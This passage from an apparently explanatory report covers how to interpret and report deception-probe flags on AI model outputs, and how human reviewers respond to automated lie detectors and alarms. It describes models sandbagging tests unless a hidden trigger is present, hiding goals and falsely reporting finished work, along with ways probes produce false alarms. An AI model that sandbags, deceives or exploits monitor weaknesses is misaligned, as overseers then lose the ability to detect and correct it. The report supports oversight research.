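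Both lessons apply to deception probes, but the comparison has limits. The council knew of no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph, as a biopsy follows a suspicious mammogram. A reviewer who doubts a coding agent's report can often rerun its tests, but one who doubts a model's denial of a hidden goal is in much the same position as the polygraph examiner. Wrongly flagging a response usually wastes reading time, whereas false positives at the CIA once left officers effectively suspended, some for years. The council also thought that polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and draw out confessions because people believe in them. There is no comparable evidence that probes have these effects on language models.

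Another difference could help reviewers. Employees are separate people, but thousands of responses may come from one model, and its lies may cluster. Suppose all 100 lies in the example occur in one kind of task, which accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 responses. Within that task, the base rate is 1 in 10, and the probe produces 73 true flags and nine false ones. Everywhere else, it produces 990 flags, all false. A reviewer who sorted the flags by task would see that the probe flagged 8% of responses in that task and 1% of the rest, and would know to check that task first.

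### Likelihood ratios and prior correction

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a result occurs with deceptive responses than with honest ones. For a flag in the example it is 0.732 / 0.01, or 73.2. For the absence of a flag it is 0.268 / 0.99, or 0.27. The ratio combines easily with any base rate, as long as both are in the form of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

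Odds of 1:999 become 73.2:999 after a flag, which is again 6.8%. If a reviewer already had other reasons to think there was a 20% chance of a lie, a flag would raise the odds from 1:4 to 73.2:4, or 95%. Those reasons have to be independent of the probe's result. If the reviewer's suspicion came from the same odd phrasing that raised the score, the calculation would count that evidence twice.

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of examiners' decisions, notes that predictive values vary with prevalence but likelihood ratios don't. Likelihood ratios also work for inconclusive results. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of Claude, for example, a safety filter blocked some of the monitoring requests, and a blocked request had a likelihood ratio of about 10 (50% / 5%).

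The same method corrects a probability for a new base rate. Researchers often test probes on sets in which half the examples are positive, as McKenzie and colleagues did for high-stakes conversations. Suppose a deception probe is perfectly calibrated on a half-deceptive test set and gives a response a score of 0.90. The odds of deception were 1 to 1 before the score and are 9 to 1 after it, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a setting where 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. A score of 0.99 would give a probability of about 9%, and a response would need a score of 0.999 to be as likely deceptive as honest.

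For any test set, the correction is

new odds = odds from the score × (odds of deception in use / odds of deception in the test)

It assumes that only the base rate has changed, which proved a risky assumption in Afrin and Shihab's tests of AI judges.

### Adding a second check

A different detector with the same recall and false-positive rate could check the 1,072 flagged responses. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 73.2% of the 73 true flags and 1% of the 999 false ones. That would leave about 54 true flags and ten false ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be right. However, recall would fall from 73 of the 100 lies to about 54.

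Now suppose that both detectors react to talk about fraud, so that the second one confirms half of the first one's false flags. It still confirms 54 lies, but also about 500 honest responses, so only 10% of the remaining flags are right. Its overall false-positive rate could still be 1%, so readers could not spot this problem from its published figures. If the second check just reruns the same probe on the same activations, every flag survives and the share of flags that are right stays at 6.8%.

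Shared misses cause the opposite problem when developers use a second detector to look for lies among unflagged responses. Two detectors with 73.2% recall would together miss about seven lies in 100 if their misses were independent, but about 27 if they missed the same lies.

Developers therefore need to measure the second check on responses that the first one flagged, especially its false flags. Some evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make different errors. McKenzie and colleagues averaged probe scores with those of language models that read the text, and the combination often did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, so they recommend using probes as a first filter, not as the only monitor. They sent the cases nearest the median probe score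 to the second monitor, which makes sense when half of the cases are positive. If only 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive, nearly all those near the median would be honest, and developers would do better to send the highest-scoring ones.

### Counts instead of percentages

Doctors and patients have the same difficulty interpreting medical tests, and psychologists have studied it for decades. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a standard example. Of 10,000 women who attend breast cancer screening, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive mammograms, or 7.8%, have cancer. Counts like these, taken from one group of people as they go through a test, are called natural frequencies.

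Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that 48% of participants solved Bayesian problems with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities, according to the literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. A later meta-analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers, McDowell and Jacobs's *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), confirmed the advantage but found lower success rates. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give its averages as 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Many participants in the 2018 study converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities and then struggled with the harder calculation.

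In a questionnaire study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that the format mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Since three quarters of participants fail even with the better format, a probe report should not leave the calculation to its reader. It can print "about 7 of every 100 flags are right" and give the counts as the explanation.

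Counts are natural frequencies only if they come from a realistic mix of responses. "The probe flags 73 of 100 lies and 1 of 100 honest responses" leaves out how rare lies are, so a reader who adds up the flags will conclude that 73 of 74 are right.

An icon array shows counts as a grid of symbols, one for each case, coloured by outcome. In a grid of 100 flags from the probe, seven symbols would have the colour for deception. The literature review describes the evidence on visual aids as mixed. McDowell and Jacobs found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when both formats came with a visual aid, perhaps because a picture gives some of the same help. Rare events are also hard to draw. A grid of all responses would need 1,000 symbols to show one lie, and a grid of flags alone leaves out the lies the probe missed.

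### How readers handle likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios make two-stage checks easier to calculate than natural frequencies do. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same virus test in both formats, in random order. For one positive result, 36.2% found the right answer with natural frequencies and 21.6% with likelihood ratios. For two positive results in a row, 4.9% did so with natural frequencies and 10.6% with likelihood ratios. With likelihood ratios, students could leave their answer as odds. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that natural frequencies beat probabilities even when a problem had more than one test, so both formats may be better than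 percentages for two-stage checks.

Schulz and colleagues also found that students rated the same test as more accurate when they saw likelihood ratios, with a median slider rating of 8 compared with −12. Reviewers could likewise be more impressed by "A flag makes a lie 73 times as likely" than by "7 of every 100 flags are right", and trust the probe too much.

Forensic scientists have the longest experience of reporting likelihood ratios to people who must make decisions. An expert might testify that a similarity between two fingerprints is 1,000 times more likely if they came from the same person than if they did not. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how laypeople understand such statements. Many of the experiments asked participants for their odds before and after the testimony, and dividing the second by the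 first shows how much weight they gave it. They usually gave it far too little, and a stated ratio of 1 million often multiplied their odds by a median of less than ten.

Another error, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat the likelihood ratio as the final odds. A reviewer who did this with the probe would read a ratio of 73.2 as a 99% chance of deception instead of 6.8%. In one of the reviewed experiments, about 8% of participants who saw a likelihood ratio gave answers that fitted this fallacy. Showing a chart that converted probabilities before the evidence into probabilities after it made no difference (9%). When an expert described evidence as "weak or limited" support for guilt, 64% of participants treated it as evidence of innocence, compared with 13% when they saw a number. Readers of a probe report might similarly take "weak evidence of deception" as evidence of honesty.

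Explaining what a likelihood ratio means barely helps people update correctly. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants videos of expert testimony, with or without an explanation. With the explanation, 7 of 232 participants updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 without it. These counts exclude people who began with even odds, because their answers are ambiguous. Some of the apparent misunderstanding may be distrust, since participants who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight.

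Error rates may be easier to use than likelihood ratios. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, gave 738 people a murder case with fingerprint evidence at one of five strengths. Some read a likelihood ratio. Others read how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs examiners had judged correctly. The second group's judgements followed the strength of the evidence more closely. In another experiment, with 499 other people, those given both kinds of information tended to discount the likelihood ratio.

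However, the error rates and the likelihood ratios did not cover the same range of evidence strength. The error rates ranged from 50% accuracy, which is worthless as evidence, to 99% accuracy, which is a likelihood ratio of 99, while the stated ratios ranged from 5 to hundreds of thousands. Participants who read ratios gave similar answers for 5 and 55, and for the three ratios from 550 upwards. The format with 100 and 100 pairs also leaves out the base rate, so readers can easily make the mistake described above for probe flags.

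These differences may matter less in a full document. *Current state*, a review of forensic DNA evidence, reports that Bali and Martire found no significant effect of format when participants read an entire expert report instead of a short extract. No participants in these studies were reviewing an AI model, and most were students or members of the public, so developers can use the results to decide what to test on reviewers but can't assume reviewers would respond the same way.

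### An unknown base rate

Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers lack real examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model with harmful goals. The base rate also depends on the kind of deception, so a single rate for "deception" would mix different problems. The National Research Council expected careless disclosure of secrets to be far more common than spying. Similarly, models may falsely report that work is finished far more often than they hide their goals.

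The council observed that reviewers can put rough bounds on an unknown rate of deception. If they thoroughly check 3,000 randomly chosen responses and find no lies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive. Counting flags is much less informative because developers rarely know a probe's false-positive rate precisely enough. The probe in the example produces 1,072 flags, but a probe with a false-positive rate of 1.07% would produce almost exactly as many if there were no lies.

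Reviewers can estimate the positive predictive value without a base rate by investigating a random sample of flags. If 7 of 100 turn out to be lies, the share of lies among all flags is probably between 3% and 14%. This works only where reviewers can establish the truth, and they learn nothing from it about the lies the probe missed.

Until such data exist, someone has to supply a starting probability. In forensic science, the expert usually reports the likelihood ratio and the court supplies the prior odds. The statisticians Lund and Iyer object that Bayesian reasoning applies to a person's own decisions and does not justify passing one person's ratio to another. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Lund and Iyer's objection has some force for probes, because the ratio depends on which lies and honest responses the builders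 chose for their test. A reviewer who uses the ratio also relies on that choice, and so needs to know what it was.

A similar division of work still seems sensible. The probe's builders can supply recall and the false-positive rate for a named test set, and the people responsible for the decision can supply a range of base rates. They should write the range down before they see any flags. Otherwise, a developer who wants to release a model could dismiss an inconvenient flag by assuming that deception is extremely rare.

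A table lets each reader find the row they consider plausible. This one uses the same probe and 100,000 responses.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if the false-positive rate is 3% | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7,320 | 900 | 89% | 73% | 2,680 |
| 1 in 100 | 732 | 990 | 43% | 20% | 268 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 27 |
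| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3 |

Reporting a single figure from this table would hide an assumption that can change the answer more than a hundredfold. The full table also shows when the uncertainty matters. If an investigation is worthwhile above a 2% chance of deception, a reviewer who thinks the base rate is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 should investigate every flag, even if the false-positive rate is 3%. But the same reviewer can't say whether a given flag is probably right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag is probably right only if more than about 1 in 74 responses is deceptive, and that threshold falls within the reviewer's range.

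## How do people respond when a machine says someone is lying?

A correct flag is useful only if the reviewer acts on it. In experiments with lie-detection software, people often overruled correct verdicts, and most did worse than the software alone. These experiments all used lies told by humans, and the software judged written text rather than a model's activations. The closest evidence on deception probes is one audit in which specialists saw probe scores and mostly disregarded them.

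### Overruling the machine

For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 written answers about people's most important plan for the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, while others pretended that a stranger's plan was their own. A classifier that counted different types of words classified 69% of a held-out set correctly. The researchers then asked 586 people to rate 325 of those answers on a slider from truthful to deceptive.

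| Who judged the answers | Accuracy | Lies caught | True answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People who could move its score by up to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who were free to overrule the classifier saw a slider that started at its score, but their results were almost the same as those of people who never saw a score. Both groups agreed with the classifier 47% of the time, so the score seems to have had almost no influence on their verdicts. The 10-point limit preserved most of the accuracy because it prevented most reversals, not because people's changes helped. The journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), also concludes that people added nothing meaningful to the classifier.

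People did no better than the classifier when it was unsure. The classifier correctly judged 62% of the 180 answers that it scored between 0.40 and 0.60, while people who could overrule it correctly judged 55%. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sending only the uncertain cases to people would have helped.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave the accused something to lose. Authors wrote true and false statements about their weekend plans, and 2,040 judges each read one statement. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgement. Without an algorithm, they accused only 19% of authors and were right 46% of the time.

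Another group of judges automatically saw the verdicts of an algorithm that was 67% accurate, though they did not know its accuracy. They accepted 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 56%, but they would have done better to follow the algorithm every time.

### People who ask for a verdict

A third group of judges could buy the algorithm's verdict for £0.05, and 31% did. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers accused the author, more than twice the rate among judges who saw the verdict automatically.

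This might seem to show that asking for a verdict makes people more willing to act on it. But the buyers selected themselves, and this could explain the whole difference. Suppose that 31% of the judges who saw the verdict automatically would have bought it, and that they followed it as the buyers did. Suppose that the other 69% ignored it and accused 20% of authors, as the non-buyers did. The share of judges who accuse after a "lie" verdict would then be

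0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% = 40%

which is the rate that the researchers observed. For "true" verdicts, the same calculation gives 15%, close to the observed 13%. von Schenk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the overall accusation rates, which fit the idea that people who would not have asked for the verdict disregarded it completely. The average acceptance rate of 40% may therefore describe hardly anyone. An organisation that measured only the average for its reviewers could miss the same kind of split.

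The buyers do not seem to have been much more inclined to accuse people in the first place. In a fourth group, the researchers withheld the verdict from judges who asked for it. These judges accused 28% of authors, while those who had not asked accused 21%, a difference that chance could explain.

Following the algorithm also meant accusing more honest people, because it labelled 47% of true statements as lies. If buyers followed its correct and incorrect verdicts equally often, they accused about 43% of honest authors, compared with about 23% for judges without an algorithm.

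### Do people reject confident accusations?

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave participants more information about the detector. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right either 54% or 89% of the time. The 373 participants in the main analysis each judged ten statements about events such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. They knew the detector's overall accuracy and saw each verdict as a position on a slider, with greater confidence shown closer to the ends. They gave their own judgments on an identical slider that started in the middle.

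Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Their answers averaged 19.4 points above the detector's score when its verdict was "lie" and 5.3 points below it when the verdict was "true". The differences grew as the detector became more confident. With the accurate detector, the gap for "lie" verdicts rose from 8 points at the lowest confidence level to 26 at the highest. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people tend to reject highly confident verdicts, especially accusations.

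However, the slider itself could produce much of this pattern. A person who ignored the detector and always answered 50 would be about 5 points away from the least confident "lie" verdicts and about 45 points from the most confident ones, so they would seem to be rejecting confident accusations.

A better test is whether people's answers moved back towards "true" as the detector became more confident of a lie. Adding the paper's average differences to the midpoint of each confidence range gives people's approximate answers.

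| Detector's confidence | "Lie" score | Answer with 89% detector | Answer with 54% detector | "True" score | Answer with 89% detector | Answer with 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 53 | 51 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Poorly confident | 36 | 47 | 51 | 65 | 69 | 65 |
| Moderately confident | 26 | 40 | 47 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Confident | 16 | 41 | 43 | 85 | 76 | 72 |
| Very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 | 95 | 80 | 72 |

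Participants generally became more suspicious as the detector's accusations became more confident. With the accurate detector, the average answer fell from 53 to 31. With the poor one, it fell from 51 to 45, and the small rise at the end could easily be due to chance. Participants' answers were less extreme than the detector's, but high confidence did not make them distrust it.

Simple averaging can explain most of the results. Suppose people answer halfway between the detector's score and their own opinion, and their own opinions average 64, slightly towards "true". The "lie" scores average about 25, so the answers would average 44.5, or 19.5 points higher than the detector's scores. The "true" scores average about 75, so the answers would average 69.5, or 5.5 points lower than the detector's scores. These are almost exactly the reported differences.

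Two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two results, so how much the gap grows with confidence is a fairer test. Averaging predicts that the gap for "lie" verdicts grows by 20 points from the lowest confidence level to the highest. It grew by 19 points with the accurate detector and 34 with the poor one. So any extra resistance to confidence appeared only with the poor detector, where giving the verdicts less weight was reasonable.

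Several of the paper's other analyses bear on this question:

- **Distance regardless of direction.** The size of the gap grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not reliably for "true" ones. This looks like a dislike of confident accusations, but a lean towards "true" would have the same effect. If people's own opinions average 64, the "true" scores fall on both sides of that figure, while the "lie" scores all fall below it and get further away as confidence rises.
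- **Distance with each detector.** With the accurate detector, the size of the gap did not differ reliably between confidence levels. With the poor one, it was larger only for very confident verdicts. This counts against a general aversion to confidence.
- **Excluded participants.** The main analysis found that the effect of confidence depended on both the verdict and the detector's accuracy. That three-way effect was no longer significant when the researchers put back the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.
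- **Ranking.** The accurate detector alone had an AUROC of 0.90, but the answers of people who used it had only 0.76. Moving every answer the same proportion of the way towards the middle would not change the AUROC, so this drop can't be a mere side effect of cautious answers. With the poor detector, people's AUROC was 0.57 and the detector's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is therefore good evidence that people made an accurate detector's verdicts worse, but only weak evidence that the detector's confidence caused this. A more direct test would count how often people reversed a verdict at each confidence level.

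The detector's confidence was also meaningless because the researchers assigned it at random, so participants lost nothing by discounting it. Discounting a calibrated probe's confidence would mean giving too little weight to useful evidence of whether its verdict is right.

### Telling people how accurate the detector is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people don't know how good a detector is. The 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Each participant picked who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI model's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

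| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in people's accuracy, hidden | Change in people's accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Only the 5-point loss and the two 10-point gains were statistically significant. Disclosing the AIs' accuracy made people rely less on the two weaker ones and prevented the loss from the worst one. It made little difference for the best one, probably because people who had no information already expected about 60% accuracy from all three. Readers of a probe report that omits the probe's accuracy might likewise assume a figure of their own.

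Even when told how accurate the AI was, people underused the best one, which was right 60% of the time. Those given this AI identified the right contestant about 37% of the time on their own and 46% to 48% of the time with its help. They would have reached 60% by always switching to its answer. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, so they thought they were about as good as the AI and saw little reason to switch. Telling them the AI's accuracy did not correct their overconfidence.

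Each AI had its own set of five transcripts, and people found the 20% AI's set harder than the others. Comparing one AI with another is therefore less reliable than comparing hidden and disclosed accuracy for the same AI.

### Specialists with real probe scores

Searches have found no controlled experiment in which human reviewers saw real deception-probe output, although one may exist. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case, an exercise run with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes similar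 to Apollo's.

The probes gave clearly raised scores on many tests for Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The auditors noticed this but did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. They estimated a 25% chance that Cedar was sandbagging and named it as the only model that should be deployed. They gave each of the three harmless models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, though they may have exaggerated their estimates because the rules required at least 90% for a correct detection. They relied mainly on transcripts and on whether different prompts improved a model's results.

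The auditors had reasons to be wary of the probes. They had tested them on held-out examples and checked that scores rose when they told a model to underperform, but they still weren't sure what the probes were detecting. Double negatives also raised the scores. The first team had trained one harmless model and one sandbagging model to use them, in order to cause false alarms, and the auditors had no way to correct for this. Another harmless model's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

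Some of this distrust was justified. The auditors ignored the probe for Oak, the other sandbagging model, because the probe's scores did not rise when they told Oak to underperform. Later analysis confirmed that the probe could not detect Oak's sandbagging.

The auditors changed their minds about Cedar when they had evidence they found more convincing. In a second phase, they could train the models, and a single worked example greatly improved Cedar's test results. They then raised their estimate from 25% to 96%.

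The exercise shows that specialists can undertrust a correct probe result when they can't tell what the probe is measuring. But it involved only one team, with no comparison group, and the team's members had trained the probes themselves, so it can't show how much the scores affected their judgement or whether a clearer report would have helped.

### Would auditors reject accusations for the same reasons?

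Levine's truth-default theory (2014) is one explanation for people's reluctance to accuse others of lying. It holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as a hidden motive, a contradiction or a warning. The assumption is usually right because most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies. The theory fits the behavior of the judges who accused only 19% of authors despite knowing that half of the statements were lies.

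The auditors in the sandbagging exercise, by contrast, knew that their job was to find sandbagging models, and they suspected all three harmless ones. One of these was a copy of the small model they had been using as a trusted reference, padded to look larger, but they still found its behaviour suspicious. A truth default may therefore matter little in an audit looking for deception, though it could matter more for reviewers who monitor routine work and see thousands of honest responses for every lie.

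Those reviewers are often right to doubt an accusation. About half of the statements in the experiments were lies, so reluctance to accuse people led to many errors. At the previous section's base rate of 1 in 1,000, most flags would be false, so the same reluctance would prevent more errors than it caused, as long as reviewers still investigated the flags.

Another explanation is that a false accusation harms the accused, and the accuser may have to answer for it. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could make accusations easier by letting people shift some of the blame onto it. But how guilty judges expected to feel about a wrong accusation did not predict whether they asked for the algorithm's verdict. People also made few accusations in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, which described no penalty for the accused. Those working without the classifier judged only about 23%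 of the answers to be lies. That is close to the 19% in the experiment with a penalty, although the two tasks differed in other ways.

Accusing an AI model of deception can have bad consequences for people, even though the model has no friendships or career that a false accusation could damage. An auditor who concludes that a model is deceptive may delay its release and cast doubt on colleagues' work. Opening a transcript to investigate a flag has neither effect. If these consequences influence auditors, they probably do so more in release decisions than in routine checks, but none of these experiments tested this.

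People's tendency to overrate their own skill seems the most likely to carry over. In Loconte and colleagues' study, participants who thought they had outperformed the detector tended to move further from its scores, with a correlation of 0.34. Even those with the 89% detector rated their own performance slightly above the detector's on average. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly to justify their earlier answers. But von Schenk and colleagues found that people were more likely to ask for a verdict if they believed the algorithm was better than they were.

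Professional experience may not solve this problem. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research finding that police officers are not significantly better than other people at detecting lies. When auditors review AI models, a lie may also leave no trace in the text, as with Hollinsworth and colleagues' two organisms. A reviewer who is confident in their reading of transcripts could easily dismiss a correct flag on such a lie.

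However, unlike the participants in these experiments, auditors can sometimes check a claim directly. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Loconte and colleagues, found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better at the task and to hurt when the AI is better. An auditor who can rerun a coding agent's tests may therefore improve on the probe's verdicts, but one who has only a model's denial to go on may well make them worse, as most participants did with their detectors.

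## When do reviewers follow alerts too readily, and when do they ignore them?

In most of the lie-detection experiments, each person made ten judgements or fewer. A reviewer with a queue of probe flags may make the same decision hundreds of times, usually with other work waiting. Researchers have studied that situation for decades in control rooms, cockpits and hospitals, where alarms signal faults and dangers rather than lies.

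### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

In theory, false alarms should mainly make people less likely to act on an alarm (compliance), because they learn that alarms can be wrong. Misses should mainly make people less willing to carry on with other work while the alarm is silent (reliance), because they learn that the alarm can fail to detect a problem.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how 56 students responded to alarms while running a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, showing a red light for a fault and a green light otherwise. They decided whether to rework each container and could not check whether the alarm was right. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good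 ones in every group, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10% of alarms were right in one group and 90% in another. Every student practised on 100 containers and then saw the system's true record.

By the second half of the experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when one alarm in ten was right, and on almost all of them when at least seven in ten were. Every student relied on green lights when these were right at least 86% of the time, even in the group where 90% of alarms were false. When green lights were right less often, some students began reworking containers that had passed. These results fit the theory well, though Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms also reduced reliance in some other experiments.

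Lowering a threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it should reduce compliance and increase reliance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this with two groups of 12 student pilots, who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. Over 80 encounters, the first group's alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and the second group's made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group responded up to a second more slowly in some conditions, which suggests lower compliance. But they steered the cursor with about 11% less error, probably because they spent less time looking for collisions that the alert had missed. They were also much better at detecting possible collisions, which the researchers could not fully explain.

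About 70% of the second group's alerts were correct. Wickens and Colcombe warn against expecting the same benefit where most alerts are false. Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments of this kind, reports that higher false-alarm rates made both tracking and memory worse.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias might call a flagged response a lie despite good evidence in the transcript that it was honest. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. A complacent reviewer might stop reading unflagged transcripts.

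According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust in the system, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

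| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may exist because the right ones helped. The experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

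*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. Its participants interpreted X-ray images before and after they saw an AI system's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. If these effects stayed the same, the feedback would lower average accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about three quarters of images, or somewhat more than half for students. The harm was far smaller than the gap in the mammogram study, perhaps partly because participants had already given their own answer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

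Evidence also comes from studies that were not simulations. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medical consultations, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. In another study it cites, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

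These clinicians seem to have behaved very differently from the people in the lie-detection experiments, who usually rejected accusations. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls the tendency to reject an algorithm's output "algorithmic aversion". One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the judges in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about their algorithm's record. Those judges accepted most of its "true" verdicts, but judges without an algorithm also believed most authors, so this is only weak evidence that a reassuring verdict makes people less careful.

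### The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue

After many false alarms, people may stop believing the alarms (the cry-wolf effect) and respond more slowly or less often (alarm fatigue). Many papers call both the cry-wolf effect. Hospitals are the best-known example. Patient monitors sound many alarms that need no action, and prescribing software shows many warnings that doctors override.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 35 students used a system whose alarms were right half the time or less. Sixteen students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all.

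Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points. Students lost as many points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, and they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. Whenever fewer than half of the alarms were right, ignoring them all gave the most correct decisions and left more time for orders. For someone reviewing a probe's flags, missing deception and investigating needlessly are usually not equally harmful. In the first section's example, an investigation is worthwhile if the chance of deception is above 2%, so a reviewer who ignores flags that are right 7% of the time makes a mistake.

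*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports further results, apparently from the same 56 students. The share of alarms that students acted on correlated at 0.65 with the share they believed were right, but at only 0.35 with how much they said they trusted the alarms. Stated trust was lowest when half the alarms were false and higher when 90% were false, perhaps because those alarms were at least predictable. Asking reviewers how much they trust a probe would therefore be a poor substitute for recording which flags they open.

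Students behaved very differently when they could check the alarms. In the second experiment, 80 students could open a display that always revealed a container's true state. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not fill orders. Nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, even when only one in ten was right. Students in that group checked most of the alarms and made the right decision on 98% of them. When nine alarms in ten were right, students made the right decision on only 87%, because they often acted without checking. Checking left less time to fill orders. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms filled about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

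A third experiment, with 60 students, raised the time needed to check an alarm to about 14 seconds. Most students still checked the unreliable alarms, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Workload mattered more than the length of a check. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added another task, and the added workload affected how well checking protected against the cry-wolf effect.

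### Air traffic control

People at work may respond to false alerts differently from students in a simulation. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning working controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but there was no evidence that their controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

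This is good evidence that a high rate of false alarms doesn't always lead to alarm fatigue. However, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on almost the same number of alerts, reports that its alerts came from five facilities. A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect.

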